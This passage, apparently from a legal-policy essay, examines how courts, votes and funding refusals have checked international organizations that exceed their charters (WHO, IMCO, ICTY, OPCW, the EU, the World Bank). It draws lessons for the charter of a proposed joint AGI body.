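A charter can define an organization's field by stating a purpose, listing permitted activities, or both, as the WHO constitution does. The list probably helped produce the 1996 result. The judges could go through the functions that the Health Assembly relied on and find that none was closely enough connected with the legality of weapons. The WHO would have had a much better chance if the constitution had stated only its objective, the highest possible level of health, and the judges had asked whether the request was appropriate for achieving it, as they did in the peacekeeping case. It might still have lost, because the argument from the UN system did not depend on the list.

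A list of functions would do little to limit an AGI body if its entries described only technical operations, such as "train models" and "deploy models", because a body with permission to deploy could deploy for any purpose. The Danube opinion adds to this problem by allowing an organization to use a listed function to its full extent unless the charter restricts it. A narrower entry would name the user and the task, such as supplying models to members' health services for research on disease, which the board could not interpret to include tax collection.

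Loose wording can keep a list from limiting an organization. A catch-all like the WHO's brings back much of the vagueness of a purpose clause, and a later tribunal may give it more weight than the judges did in 1996. General nouns are risky too. Los Angeles Times' *United Nations' top court says right to strike is protected* (2026) notes that the word "strike" never appears in the 1948 labour convention. Orlando Advocate reports that the court's judges still found that strikes could come within the ordinary meaning of the "activities" of workers' organizations. Judge Peter Tomka, who dissented, thought this stretched the convention beyond what states had agreed to.

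Drafters could close these gaps by leaving out the catch-all and adding that the body may do nothing that is not on the list, an express prohibition that implied powers cannot override. But the body could not then respond to needs its founders had not foreseen. Suppose criminals used a stolen model to attack hospitals, and the members wanted the body's help in repairing the hospitals' software. The body could start at once under a purpose clause about preventing destructive uses of AI, but if it had a closed list that omitted such work, it would have to wait for an amendment or a separate agreement. Founders could put defensive work on the list from the beginning, but they would have to word it so that the board could not count breaking into a rival's computers as defence.

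## Who decides whether an organization has exceeded its powers

A closed list of activities limits an organization only if someone can rule on what the list covers. The International Court of Justice could rule on the WHO's powers in 1996 because the WHO had asked it for an advisory opinion, which the court refused to give. An organization can usually expand its activities without asking a court for anything, so it tends to be the first to rule on whether its charter allows them.

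### Organs that judge themselves

When governments drafted the UN Charter in San Francisco in 1945, some wanted the International Court of Justice to have final authority to interpret it, but the conference did not accept the idea. A committee at the conference expected each organ to interpret the parts of the Charter that applied to its own work, according to a report quoted in *The Legal Validity of Ultra Vires Decisions of International Organizations* (Osieke, 1983). The committee added that an interpretation would not be binding unless it was generally acceptable, but did not say who would decide whether it was.

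The International Court of Justice relied on this history in the 1962 peacekeeping case. Since the founders had named no final interpreter, it concluded that each organ must, "in the first place at least, determine its own jurisdiction". The court also presumed that an action suited to one of the UN's purposes is within the UN's powers. Even if the wrong organ had acted, the UN might still have to pay, much as a company may have to honour a contract that its agent had no authority to sign. If the Secretary-General ran up debts carrying out a Security Council resolution that claimed to be for the maintenance of peace, members had to presume that those debts were the UN's.

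Such a presumption does little harm where an objector can rebut it in court. No UN member can do that alone, because only UN organs and authorized agencies can ask for an advisory opinion. France wanted the General Assembly to ask whether the spending decisions conformed to the Charter, but the Assembly rejected its amendment (*Separate Opinion of Judge Morelli*). Judge Bustamante thought the Court had to examine the question anyway (*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Bustamante*, 1962). He reasoned that the Charter is the standard for everything the UN does, so nobody could say whether members owed the money without first asking whether the operations were lawful. He also held that a member who believes an organ has broken the Charter has a right to challenge its decision. The Charter provides no forum for exercising that right, so in practice the presumption is often conclusive.

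The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank each have the power to interpret their own charters. An executive board decides disputes between the organization and a member over what the charter means, and a member that disagrees can appeal to the board of governors, whose decision is final. Votes on the executive boards depend mainly on each member's financial stake, so the members who carried a disputed decision can usually also carry the ruling on whether it was lawful. The IMF's appeal process reduces this advantage slightly, because appeals go to a committee of governors with one vote each, and the full board can overrule the committee only with 85% of the total votes.

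Self-interpretation gives creditors and borrowers a quick answer and leaves the decision to people who know the institution well. But it gives an outvoted member very little protection. MacAskill's draft treaty would produce much the same arrangement by default, since it weights votes by investment and names nobody else to interpret the text.

### The committee that left out Liberia

The International Court of Justice has occasionally found that an organ broke its organization's charter. The clearest case concerned the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization (IMCO), the UN's shipping agency, now called the International Maritime Organization. In January 1959 its first Assembly had to elect a fourteen-member Maritime Safety Committee. Article 28(a) of IMCO's charter required at least eight of the members to be "the largest ship-owning nations".

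Liberia ranked third and Panama eighth in registered tonnage. Many of their ships belonged to foreigners who had registered them there for convenience. The British delegate argued that the ships had to belong to the country in a real sense, and that neither state could contribute much to safety at sea. The American delegate replied that the two together had 15% of the world's active fleet. The Assembly voted on the countries one by one, rejected Liberia by 14 votes to 11 and Panama by 14 to 9, and gave the places to the countries ranked ninth and tenth. Liberia then proposed asking the Court for an opinion, and the Assembly agreed.

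In the International Court of Justice's *Constitution of the Maritime Safety Committee of the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization* (1960), Britain and the Netherlands argued that the word "elected" implied a choice, and that the Assembly could therefore decide for itself which states had an important interest in maritime safety and which really counted as ship-owning nations. The judges rejected this by nine votes to five. They read "shall be" as an order and reasoned that if the Assembly could disregard it, the rest of the clause would have no purpose and the Assembly's discretion would become the "supreme rule". They measured ship ownership by registered tonnage, partly because the Assembly itself used tonnage to calculate members' fees. The British delegate had also said during the debate that looking into the nationality of shareholders would be unnecessarily complicated,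 which helped the other side.

The organization complied. In April 1961 its Assembly dissolved the unlawful committee, which had been at work for more than two years, and ordered a new one that followed the Court's reading. The same resolution, contained in IMCO's *Report on Request by the First Assembly for an Advisory Opinion* (1961), "adopted and confirmed" everything the old committee had done. The new committee included Liberia but not Panama, which had only just made the top eight in 1959.

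IMCO gave up little by complying, because the dispute was about seats on a committee that could only make recommendations. It also had a reason to keep Liberia involved. The judges pointed out that its safety recommendations would achieve little without the states that had jurisdiction over much of the world's shipping.

The charter's wording also helped the court. Once the judges had decided which figures to use, anyone with a copy of *Lloyd's Register of Shipping* could identify the eight largest fleets. A court could similarly apply MacAskill's threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP, but would find it much harder to decide whether a model was "beneficial".

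A joint AGI body founded outside the UN system could not ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion. Its charter could instead let members sue one another there over what the treaty requires. The judgment would bind the states in the case but not the organization, because only states can be parties before the Court.

### A tribunal that examined its own creation

In May 1993 the Security Council set up the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) to try people for war crimes. The UN Charter does not mention criminal courts. Duško Tadić, the first person the tribunal tried, argued that the Council had no power to create it. The trial judges refused to consider the argument, saying their job was to try crimes, not to review the Council.

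The appeals judges took the opposite view in the ICTY's *Decision on the Defence Motion for Interlocutory Appeal on Jurisdiction* (1995). They started from the principle of *Kompetenz-Kompetenz*, under which every court has the power to determine its own jurisdiction, even if its founding text does not mention it. A national court can leave a question to another court, but international law has no such division of labour, so each tribunal has to settle the matter for itself. The tribunal would have had no authority to try anyone if the Council had created it unlawfully. The judges also cited the 1954 opinion on the UN's staff tribunal, which showed that a political organ can create a court that is independent of it.

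The appeals judges said they would examine the Council's decision only to find out whether they could try Tadić, and would not act as a constitutional court for the UN. One of the five judges, Li Haopei, thought even this went too far. The chamber then held that the Council had acted lawfully, because the Charter lets it choose measures short of force to restore peace. Klip (1995), in *Appeals Chamber Yugoslav War Crimes Tribunal Confirms Jurisdiction*, notes that the appeals judges confirmed the tribunal's jurisdiction partly for different reasons from the trial judges.

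The Tadić case is weak evidence that a court would ever rule against the body that created it, since a win for Tadić would have put the judges out of work and stopped every other prosecution at the tribunal. Still, the judges claimed a power of review that the Security Council had not expressly given them. Tadić could raise his objection only because the Council needed judges to convict him. If a joint AGI body fined a company for an unlicensed training run and asked a court to collect the fine, the company could likewise argue that the body had no power to impose it. Nobody would have that opportunity when the board deployed its own model, because deployment does not require a court.

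### Members that would not pay

The 1962 opinion did not end the argument over peacekeeping costs. The Secretary-General asked the UN General Assembly's budget committee to follow the tradition that the UN's main organs uphold one another's decisions. Later in the same debate, according to the Assembly's records, a delegate still called the financing a violation of the Charter. The Assembly accepted the opinion in December 1962, but the Soviet Union kept refusing to pay for either force, and France refused to pay for the one in the Congo.

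Under Article 19 of the Charter, a member loses its vote in the Assembly if its arrears reach the amount it owed for the previous two full years. The Soviet Union had passed that limit by the session that opened in December 1964, and France passed it in January 1965. The United States insisted on applying Article 19, and the Soviet Union warned that it might leave the UN. To avoid a confrontation, the members went almost the whole session without voting and approved only what nobody objected to, which left the Assembly unable to do most of its work. In August 1965 the US ambassador, Arthur Goldberg, announced that the United States would no longer press for Article 19 to be applied, but that it reserved the same freedom to withhold money if it had strong reasons.

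Withholding money worked where legal argument had failed because the objectors needed a majority of the judges to win in court but could refuse to pay without anyone else's agreement. The UN cannot seize a government's assets, and using the one penalty it had would have risked driving out the Soviet Union, a superpower that paid about 15% of its regular budget. The other members preferred to keep the Soviet Union in the UN, even if it did not pay its arrears.

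The refusals to pay did not stop the operations. Other members and a bond issue covered much of the cost, the Congo force stayed until June 1964, and the Suez force remained until Egypt asked it to leave in 1967. But the refusals did affect how the UN funded the new force it sent to Cyprus in 1964, which relied on voluntary contributions and the governments that supplied the troops.

Some lawyers think members are entitled to do this. Osieke cites the scholar Dan Ciobanu, who argued that UN members have a "right of last resort" to correct for themselves decisions they consider unlawful. But a member can withhold payment just as effectively when it is wrong about the law, as the Court had just found France and the Soviet Union to be. In 1982 the United States refused to pay its share of the preparations for a new seabed authority, arguing that these were not proper UN expenses, although it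 also opposed the underlying treaty. A large contributor can therefore stop paying for activities it dislikes and find a legal reason afterwards.

Members of a joint AGI body could use this method only while the body still needed something from them. If they paid their investment in advance, they would have no money to withhold when a dispute over deployment arose.

### The chemical weapons vote of 2018

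The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the 1993 convention that bans such weapons. From 2015 to 2017, the OPCW and the UN jointly investigated who had used them in Syria. The investigation ended after Russia vetoed its renewal in the Security Council. In June 2018, Britain proposed that the OPCW's own staff identify the users.

Under the convention, decisions of substance need two-thirds of the members present and voting. The proposal passed by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions, according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. Russia pointed out that 111 of the 193 members had not voted for it, but this did not affect the result because the two-thirds rule applies only to members present and voting.

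The more serious objection was that the decision was ultra vires. Kalamanov (2018), the head of the Russian delegation, expressed its "categorical disagreement" in *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov*. He argued that no organ of the OPCW had a mandate to assign blame, that members could create such a mandate only by amending the convention, and that attribution was part of the Security Council's power to coerce states. Russia's UN ambassador had made a similar argument before the vote. The Arms Control Association's *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame* reports that he called an agreement within the Council, where Russia had a veto, the only legitimate way to restore the investigations.

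Russia's legal argument could still be right even though its motive was political. Orakhelashvili (2020), in *The Attribution Decision Adopted by the OPCW's Conference of States Parties*, largely agrees with it. He accepts that the convention gives the organization the broad task of ensuring that members implement its provisions. But he argues that verification is about whether a state possesses chemical weapons, while attribution is about what it did in a particular conflict, so the power to verify does not include the power to attribute. He adds that the convention requires the organization to verify in the least intrusive way possible.

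His distinction is too sharp, because the convention's verification annex also provides for investigations of alleged use, in which inspectors must report anything they find that might help identify the origin of the weapons. Naming the attacker would go only a little further, though the annex does not provide for it. The decision would probably stand under the presumption from 1962, but it might well fail Hackworth's test, which allows an implied power only if an express one requires it.

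No court has settled the question. The convention allows the OPCW to request an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice, with the UN General Assembly's authorization, but the members who had won the vote had no reason to ask. Two members can take a dispute to the Court only if both agree. Russia therefore tried to contest the new powers by vote. In November 2018, members voted 82 to 30 against a Russian-backed proposal aimed at those powers, as The Moscow Times (2018) reported. Russia and Iran also forced the organization's first vote on its budget, which included money for the investigators, and lost by 99 to 27, according to Gulf Times' *Chemical arms body wins more funding*.

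Russia had much less financial leverage over the OPCW than the Soviet Union had in the 1960s dispute. Russia's share of the OPCW's budget was about 3%, and Orakhelashvili notes that voluntary contributions were to provide a further €1.3 million for the new work in 2019. In 2020 the investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had carried out three chemical attacks in 2017, and the following year the members suspended Syria's voting rights.

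### Void, voidable or cured

Even when everyone agrees that an act exceeded an organization's powers, lawyers disagree about its legal effect. If the act is void, it never had any effect, and members may ignore it without waiting for a ruling. If it is voidable, it remains valid until someone with authority sets it aside. A third view is that members can cure the defect by accepting the act for long enough without protest, which is called acquiescence. Osieke wrote in 1983 that the international community had not yet formulated any general principles for choosing between these views.

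Those who consider such acts void argue that an organization has only the powers its members conferred on it, so an act outside those powers cannot bind them. Osieke quotes Duke Pollard, who argued that an act's status does not depend on whether any court exists to review it, because a court only declares what was already the case. But without a court, any member can declare void any act it dislikes. Morelli tried to limit this problem in 1962. He thought UN acts could not be voidable, because nobody in the UN has the power to annul them. They had to be either valid or void, and he would treat them as void only if the defect was especially serious.

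Voidability works best when a court can annul decisions. Kawashima (1968), in *Some Aspects of Illegal Acts of International Organizations*, describes such a system in the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the European Union. A member government had one month to ask the Community's court to annul a decision for lack of competence. The Dutch and Italian governments won cases on this ground in 1960. The time limit gives everyone certainty, but it also lets an unlawful decision stand if nobody challenges it in time.

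IMCO's response in 1961 does not fit neatly with either theory. The Assembly avoided the theoretical problem by dissolving and replacing the committee while confirming its earlier work. There would have been nothing to dissolve if the committee had been void from the start, and its work would not have needed confirming if it had been valid until 1961.

Acquiescence is hard to interpret because states stay silent for many reasons. Osieke gives the example of Namibia, which several organizations admitted as a full member while South Africa still ruled it. Many governments doubted that this was compatible with the organizations' rules. Some of them raised no formal objection, or even voted in favour, because they did not want to appear to support apartheid. Their conduct is poor evidence that they had agreed to a wider reading of the charters. In the OPCW's case, Russia's repeated protests make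 it hard to argue that Russia has accepted the new power, however routine its use becomes.

Later work has done more to clarify who is responsible for an ultra vires act than whether the act is valid. In 2011 the UN's International Law Commission concluded that conduct by an organ or agent counts as the organization's own, even if it exceeded their authority, provided that they acted in an official capacity and within the organization's overall functions. An organization can therefore be responsible for harm caused by an act its charter forbade.

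For a joint AGI body, the timing of a ruling would often matter more than its label, because nobody could recall a model's weights once the board had released them. The charter could suspend a disputed decision until someone has ruled on it. Osieke cites the Chicago Convention on civil aviation, which suspends certain decisions of the aviation agency's council when a state appeals. The same rule could apply to releasing weights or deploying a model. But a single member could then hold up a lawful decision, so the founders would need a tribunal that could rule within days or weeks.

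### The possible judges compared

| Judge | Speed | Independence | Power to compel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The organ itself | Immediate | None, since it judges its own decision | Can reverse its decision, but seldom has a reason to |
| International Court of Justice, by advisory opinion | Seven months on peacekeeping costs, over fourteen on IMCO | High, but an organ or agency has to ask first | None, because the opinion is not binding in itself |
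| A tribunal examining its own creation | Under eight weeks for Tadić's appeal, but more than two years after the Council acted | Partial, since the judges' own positions are at stake | Can refuse to try the case, but cannot annul the Council's decision |
| Individual members | As soon as a payment is due | None, since each judges in its own interest | Can withhold their own money, which matters most if they pay a large share |

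## National constitutional courts and the growth of European Union powers

A European Union government that thinks a new EU law exceeds the EU's powers can ask the EU's own court, the European Court of Justice, to annul it, and the other members cannot block the case. UN members have no such remedy. Several national constitutional courts also claim the right to review whether the EU has exceeded its powers. Judges should therefore be better able to hold the EU to its charter than other international organizations. Yet the EU's powers have grown for decades, partly without any formal grant from the members, which critics call competence creep.

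### How the powers grew

Two treaty clauses made much of this growth possible because they define a power by its goal rather than its subject. Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows the EU to harmonize national laws to create and maintain the internal market, in which goods, people, services and capital move freely between members. Almost any difference between national laws can hinder trade. When the EU's institutions and the French government defended one such law in court, they listed earlier EU measures on the advertising of medicines, genetically modified organisms, the dates of summer time and the dialling code for international calls, according to the judgment's text, published by the Luxembourg archive CVCE. Since 1987, most laws under this clause have needed only a weighted majority of governments, so a government can lose the vote and still have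 to apply the law.

Article 352, the flexibility clause, is close to a written version of the implied powers doctrine. If the EU needs a power to reach one of its objectives and the treaties do not provide it, the governments can create it by unanimous vote, now with the European Parliament's consent. In the 1970s they used an earlier version of the clause to set up a regional development fund and protect wild birds, before the treaties mentioned regional or environmental policy. The EU court set a limit in 1996, when it advised that the clause did not allow the EU to join the European Convention on Human Rights, because joining would in effect have amended the treaties.

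The court also expanded EU law. In 1964 it held that European law takes precedence over conflicting national law, a rule that the founding treaty did not contain. *Mangold* (2005) concerned a German law that let employers hire people aged 52 or over on fixed-term contracts without giving a reason. An EU directive banned age discrimination at work, but Germany's deadline for putting it into effect had not yet passed. The court told German judges to disregard the national law anyway, because a ban on age discrimination was already a general principle of EU law. It derived this principle partly from the member states' shared constitutional traditions, though only two of them had an express constitutional ban of this kind, as Germany's Federal Constitutional Court noted in its *Headnotes to the Order of the Second Senate of 6 July 2010* (2010).

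### Posters, parasols and ashtrays

In July 1998 the EU banned almost all advertising and sponsorship by tobacco companies. The treaty expressly barred the EU from harmonizing national laws to protect health, so the legislators relied on the internal market clause. Germany, which had voted against the ban, asked the European Court of Justice to annul it. British cigarette manufacturers brought a parallel case. Both argued that the ban was really a health measure and that its effects on trade were incidental.

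The court agreed that the EU lacked the power and annulled the whole directive, as the European Court of Justice's *The Court annuls the directive on the advertising and sponsorship of tobacco* (2000) explains. The judges held that the clause did not give the EU a general power to regulate the market. A law had to "genuinely have as its object" the improvement of the market. It was not enough that national laws differed and might one day obstruct trade, the judges reasoned, because that standard would leave them nothing to review.

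The judges then considered each banned form of advertising. Magazines cross borders, and as more countries banned tobacco advertisements, it would become harder to sell the same magazine everywhere. A common rule for magazines could therefore help trade, but a ban on posters, or on branded parasols and ashtrays in hotels and cafés, could not. The directive also let members keep stricter rules, so even products that complied with it were not guaranteed free movement. The judges did accept that health could be a decisive reason for a law, provided the law also actually helped the market work.

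This showed the EU how to draft a second law. Within days the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, said it would press ahead with new legislation (Watson, 2000, *EU to phase out tobacco advertising despite ruling*). A narrower directive followed in 2003, covering the press, radio, the internet and the sponsorship of cross-border events, but not posters or ashtrays. Germany challenged this directive too and lost in 2006. The legal scholar Stephen Weatherill has described the court's case law as a drafting guide for legislators, who learned which justifications to write into a law.

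For the next 25 years, lawyers cited the tobacco judgment as almost the only case in which the court had struck down a major law because the EU had no power to pass it. Under the same clause, the court upheld a ban on most oral tobacco, a cybersecurity agency and a cap on the price of mobile calls abroad. The EU's lawyers check proposals in advance and governments may drop the doubtful ones, so the low number of annulments does not by itself prove that the court was lax. But if the clause can support both a product ban and a price cap, few subjects are clearly outside it.

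A more recent case tested an express prohibition. The treaties exclude pay and the right of association from the EU's powers over working conditions. In October 2022 the EU nevertheless adopted a directive on adequate minimum wages, and Denmark, with Sweden's support, asked the European Court of Justice to annul it. According to *The Court confirms the validity of a large part of the Directive* (European Court of Justice, 2025), the judges held on 11 November 2025 that the exclusion covers only "direct interference" in pay, not every measure that affects it, because otherwise the EU's powers over working conditions would lose their substance.

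The judges found direct interference in two places. The directive listed criteria that governments had to use when setting a statutory minimum wage, and it prevented governments with automatic indexation from lowering the wage. The court annulled those two provisions and upheld the rest, including the rules that promote collective bargaining. Both annulled provisions applied only to countries with a statutory minimum wage, which Denmark does not have. In *Commission welcomes the judgment of the EU Court* (2025), the European Commission welcomed the judgment as largely confirming the directive. The case resembles the International Court of Justice's treatment of "action" in the peacekeeping opinion. In both cases, the judges enforced the prohibition but read its key term so narrowly that most of the disputed activity fell outside it.

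### Germany's claim to a last word

National judges had meanwhile asked what would happen if the EU court failed to keep the EU within its powers. In October 1993, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (1993) allowed the country to ratify the Maastricht Treaty, which created the EU, but claimed the right to examine whether EU acts stayed within the powers Germany had transferred. It held that acts that went further would not be binding in Germany.

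The court based this claim on the right to vote. Germans elect a parliament, the Bundestag, which approved a specific transfer of powers to the EU. If EU institutions exercise powers beyond that transfer, they take them from the voters' representatives without consent. Any German voter can therefore bring a complaint.

In June 2009 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court developed the argument in its ruling on the Lisbon Treaty, which reorganized the EU. The ruling, *Act Approving the Treaty of Lisbon compatible with the Basic Law* (2009), sets out two kinds of check. In ultra vires review, the court examines whether an EU act exceeds the powers conferred on the EU. In identity review, it examines whether the act violates the core of the German constitution, which even the German parliament cannot change. The judges also held that Germany may not give the EU the power to extend its own powers.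 They called this power *Kompetenz-Kompetenz*. The Yugoslav tribunal had used the same term for something more modest, a court's power to determine its own jurisdiction.

The Lisbon ruling held that the German government may agree to use the flexibility clause only after both chambers of the German parliament have approved, because the clause could cover almost anything. Since using the clause requires unanimity, this gave German legislators a veto. The veto is probably the most effective limit on competence creep that the court has imposed, and it applies before the EU acts, so no one has to prove that an act is unlawful.

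### The Honeywell test

The court first applied its ultra vires review in detail in 2010, in the *Honeywell* case. A car parts company had hired 56 unemployed people on fixed-term contracts, 13 of them aged 52 or over. One of the 13 sued for a permanent job, and Germany's highest labour court ruled in his favour because of *Mangold*. The company complained that *Mangold* exceeded the EU's powers.

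The Federal Constitutional Court rejected the complaint and set two conditions for finding an EU act ultra vires:

- The act must manifestly exceed the EU's powers.
- It must cause a structurally significant shift in the division of powers, to the detriment of the member states.

Before making such a finding, the court must also give the EU court a chance to rule on the act. It must then allow the EU judges "a certain margin of error" and may not replace their reading of the treaties with its own merely because another reading is possible.

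*Mangold* survived this test easily. The German judges held that even an untenable legal method would not put a ruling outside the EU's powers unless the EU had in effect gained new ones, so they did not decide whether the reasoning in *Mangold* was sound. The EU had gained no new powers, because the governments had already adopted the directive against age discrimination. One judge, Herbert Landau, dissented because he thought the majority had made it too hard to find that the EU had exceeded its powers. After the Lisbon ruling, observers had wondered whether the court's bark would "once again be worse than its bite", as *German Federal Constitutional Court* (2011) puts it, and *Honeywell* suggested that it would.

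### The bond purchases

In March 2015 the European Central Bank (ECB) began a programme to buy government bonds on the financial markets. Its aim was to increase the money supply and raise inflation to just under 2%. The national central banks of the euro countries made most of the purchases, and Germany's Bundesbank made the largest share. By November 2019 purchases under the programme totalled about €2.1 trillion.

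The treaties put the ECB in charge of monetary policy, leave economic policy mainly to the member states, and forbid the ECB to finance governments. Several groups of Germans complained that the programme broke these rules. As *Honeywell* required, the German judges referred the questions to the EU court in Luxembourg. In December 2018 that court ruled that the programme was within the ECB's mandate and did not amount to financing governments. It had checked only whether the ECB had made a manifest error.

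On 5 May 2020 the German judges refused to accept part of that answer, by seven votes to one according to Freshfields' *The ECB's bond purchase programme in the crosshairs* (2020). The Federal Constitutional Court's *ECB decisions on the Public Sector Purchase Programme exceed EU competences* (2020) summarizes their reasoning. They started from the principle of proportionality, under which the EU may do no more than its objectives require. A programme of this size affects savers, tenants, shareholders and banks, makes borrowing cheaper for governments, and keeps failing companies alive. The judges held that such effects belong to economic policy and had to be weighed against the monetary aim to determine whether the ECB had stayed within its powers. They found that the EU court had ignored these effects, and called its approach "simply untenable from a methodological perspective" because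 it allowed the ECB to expand its powers step by step on its own authority. They concluded that the EU court had exceeded its own mandate, so its ruling on this point did not bind them.

The German judges could then examine the ECB's decisions for themselves. They found no sign that the ECB had weighed the economic effects, either at the start or later, so they held that the decisions were ultra vires. As Just Money points out, they did not rule that such purchases categorically fall outside monetary policy. They had considerable doubts about the EU court's reasoning on the ban on financing governments but accepted its answer.

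The judgment is hard to reconcile with *Honeywell*. In 2010 a bad legal method was not enough to justify refusing to follow the EU court, but in 2020 it was the main reason for refusing. The German judges could reply that far more was at stake in 2020, since a central bank that nobody reviews closely can take over a large part of economic policy. But under the EU treaties, conferral determines which powers the EU has, and proportionality governs how it uses them. Failing to give an explanation therefore looks more like misusing a power than lacking one, and a court could correct it by asking for the explanation.

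The German court has no authority over the ECB, so it addressed German institutions. It required the government and the Bundestag to press the ECB for a proportionality assessment. It also barred the Bundesbank from taking part in the programme after a transition of at most three months, unless the ECB's Governing Council adopted a new decision that showed convincingly that the economic effects were not disproportionate. Without such a decision, the Bundesbank would also have had to plan the sale of the bonds it already held.

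The EU court responded three days later that it alone can rule that an EU institution has broken EU law, according to European Sources Online's *BVerfG Judgment regarding ECB's Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP)*. The ECB discussed the costs and benefits of its purchases at its regular meeting in early June. The Bundesbank passed ECB documents, some classified, to the German finance ministry, and members of the Bundestag could read them in a secure room. On 2 July the Bundestag declared the ECB's assessment sufficient by a broad majority, and the Bundesbank kept buying. Some of the complainants disagreed and asked for an enforcement order and access to the classified documents. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Unsuccessful applications for an order of execution* (2021) reports that the judges rejected these requests in April 2021, reasoning that the government and parliament had wide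 discretion in how they complied.

The Commission still opened proceedings against Germany in June 2021, because the German court's ruling had deprived an EU judgment of its legal effect. It dropped them in December, after Germany formally declared that it recognized the primacy of EU law and the authority of the EU court (IEU Monitoring, *Primacy of EU law*). The German government could not make that promise on behalf of its constitutional court, which is independent and has not given up its claim to review. But the court has used the claim cautiously since that ruling. In April 2021 it declined to block the EU's plan to borrow up to €750 billion for pandemic recovery (Wahl 2021, *German Federal Constitutional Court Paves Way for EU's Recovery Instrument*), and in December 2022 it rejected the underlying complaints.

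### Prague, Copenhagen and Warsaw

The Czech Constitutional Court declared an EU judgment ultra vires eight years before the German court did. After Czechoslovakia split, some Czechs received lower Slovak pensions because their employer had been based in Slovakia. The Czech court ordered a supplement for Czech citizens, but in 2011 the EU court held that the supplement discriminated against other EU nationals. In January 2012 the Czech court ruled that judgment ultra vires because EU rules on people who move between countries did not apply to people whose country had split. It did so without first referring the question to the EU court. The dispute was partly with another Czech court, which had asked the EU court about the supplement.

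The Danish case of 2016 followed from *Mangold*. A Danish law denied severance pay to some dismissed workers who could draw a pension. The EU court told the Danish courts to set the law aside under the general principle against age discrimination, even in a dispute between a private employer and a worker. Denmark's Supreme Court refused by eight votes to one and ruled for the employer. It held that parliament, in approving Denmark's accession to the EU, had not agreed that an unwritten principle could override Danish law in such a dispute. The ruling had little effect on other workers because parliament had already changed the law.

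Poland's rulings had much wider consequences. The EU court had ordered Poland to suspend a judicial disciplinary chamber whose independence was in doubt, and had held that national courts could examine whether judges had been properly appointed. In July 2021 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal held that such orders exceeded the EU's powers. In October, at the prime minister's request, it declared parts of the EU treaties, as the EU court interpreted them, incompatible with the Polish constitution. The EU court fined Poland €1 million a day over the chamber, and the Commission deducted the money from Poland's EU funds.

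The court gave its full answer on 18 December 2025. According to the European Court of Justice's *Rule of law* (2025), the judges held that the Polish rulings had violated the primacy of EU law and the right to effective judicial protection. They also held that the Polish tribunal was not an independent court, because of serious irregularities in the appointment of three of its judges and its president. National courts, they said, "cannot unilaterally determine the scope and limits" of the EU's powers. A national court with doubts may refer a question to the Court of Justice, but must accept the answer. Wahl (2026), in *ECJ Reprimands Polish Constitutional Court and Denies its Independence*, reads this as ruling out ultra vires review by any national constitutional court, which would include Germany's. The Polish tribunal responded that the judgment rested on a false premise and had no effect,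 according to Brussels Signal's *EU's top court rules that Polish Constitutional Court is illegitimate* (2025).

### Restraint or selective obedience

The German judges stated the dilemma fairly in both 2010 and 2020. EU law would stop being uniform across the EU if every member's courts could readily decide which EU acts are valid, but if none of them could, the EU's institutions would have sole authority over the treaties, even when their interpretation amounted to an amendment.

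Supporters of national review point out that the EU depends on national institutions to carry out its decisions. A German court can command the Bundesbank but not the ECB, and the ECB had an assessment ready within a month. National review also seems to have had a longer influence. In 2014 the German court referred questions about an earlier ECB bond-buying plan to the EU court, which approved the plan but named safeguards for such purchases. The German judges relied on safeguards of this kind in 2020, including a 33% cap on the share of any bond issue that the central banks could hold, when they found no clear breach of the ban on financing governments. This influence had limits, because in March 2020 the ECB launched a separate pandemic programme that was exempt from the cap.

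Opponents can point to Poland, where the government asked for a ruling that excused it from obligations it disliked. They can also point out that each ruling applies in only one country, so it does not narrow the EU's powers elsewhere. France's highest administrative court had this danger in mind in 2021, when it refused the French government's request to review whether an EU judgment on phone and internet data exceeded the EU's powers.

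The German case differs from the Polish one because Germany's court is independent, asked the EU court first, and left the ECB an easy way to comply. But the German court imposed those conditions on itself, and another court can claim the same right without accepting them. On the evidence so far, national review has made EU institutions explain themselves better and design their programmes more carefully, but it has not forced the EU to give up a power. The Lisbon ruling's requirement of parliamentary approval has probably done more to limit the EU's growth than any finding that an act was ultra vires.

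### What a joint AGI body would share with the EU

The proposed body would have a broad goal that a majority can invoke, which is the feature that did most to expand the EU's powers. The goal in MacAskill's draft treaty, "beneficial" AGI, is at least as elastic as the EU's goal of a working internal market. The draft names no court, so the body would not automatically have the EU's internal check. The founders could add a court that could annul the board's decisions, and could let any member bring a case. The EU's record suggests that such a court would remove the worst excesses and approve most of the rest. It would also be slow by the standards of AI development. The tobacco case took almost two years and the minimum wage case took almost three.

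National courts could still try to intervene. Germany is one of the nine proposed founders, and its constitutional court, which has also examined how far NATO may change without the Bundestag's consent, might well hear a complaint. It could forbid the German government to vote for an unlawful deployment or to pay for it. But if the organization ran the model in its own data centres with its own staff, it would not need a national institution such as the Bundesbank to carry out its decisions. The German court's order would matter only if the organization depended on something that Germany could withhold. If the computers were in the United States, American judges would be better placed to act, but they usually leave disputes over foreign policy to Congress and the president.

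A demand for reasons worked against the ECB, but it would also be weaker against a joint AGI body. The ECB publishes its decisions, and economists can estimate their effects from public data. Even so, German legislators could read part of its defence only in a secure room, and the complainants never saw it. A joint AGI body would keep far more secret, because details of a model's abilities could help a thief or a rival. A few officials with security clearance would have to judge whether the body's explanation was good enough, and their government might have voted for the deployment under review.

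Under MacAskill's draft, members accept limits on large training runs outside the project, and the body would depend on national institutions to enforce those limits against their own companies. A company could ask its national court to declare the limits ultra vires, much as the German car parts company did with *Mangold*. If it won, the limits would no longer apply in that country, but the joint laboratory would carry on as before. National review could therefore weaken the body's control over dangerous AI outside the project more easily than it could restrain how the body uses its own AI.

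## The World Bank's ban on political activity

The EU court weakened an express ban on regulating pay by reading it narrowly. At the World Bank, which lends to governments for development, no court has ruled on the charter's ban on political activity. The Bank's own lawyers have decided what the ban covers, and they have allowed more and more activities even though its wording has not changed.

Article IV, section 10 of the World Bank's *IBRD Articles of Agreement* bars the Bank and its officers from interfering in a member's politics or letting a member's political character influence their decisions. "Only economic considerations shall be relevant", and the Bank must weigh them impartially. The rule against interference restricts the Bank's actions, while the rest of the section restricts its reasons for acting, which are much harder for outsiders to check.

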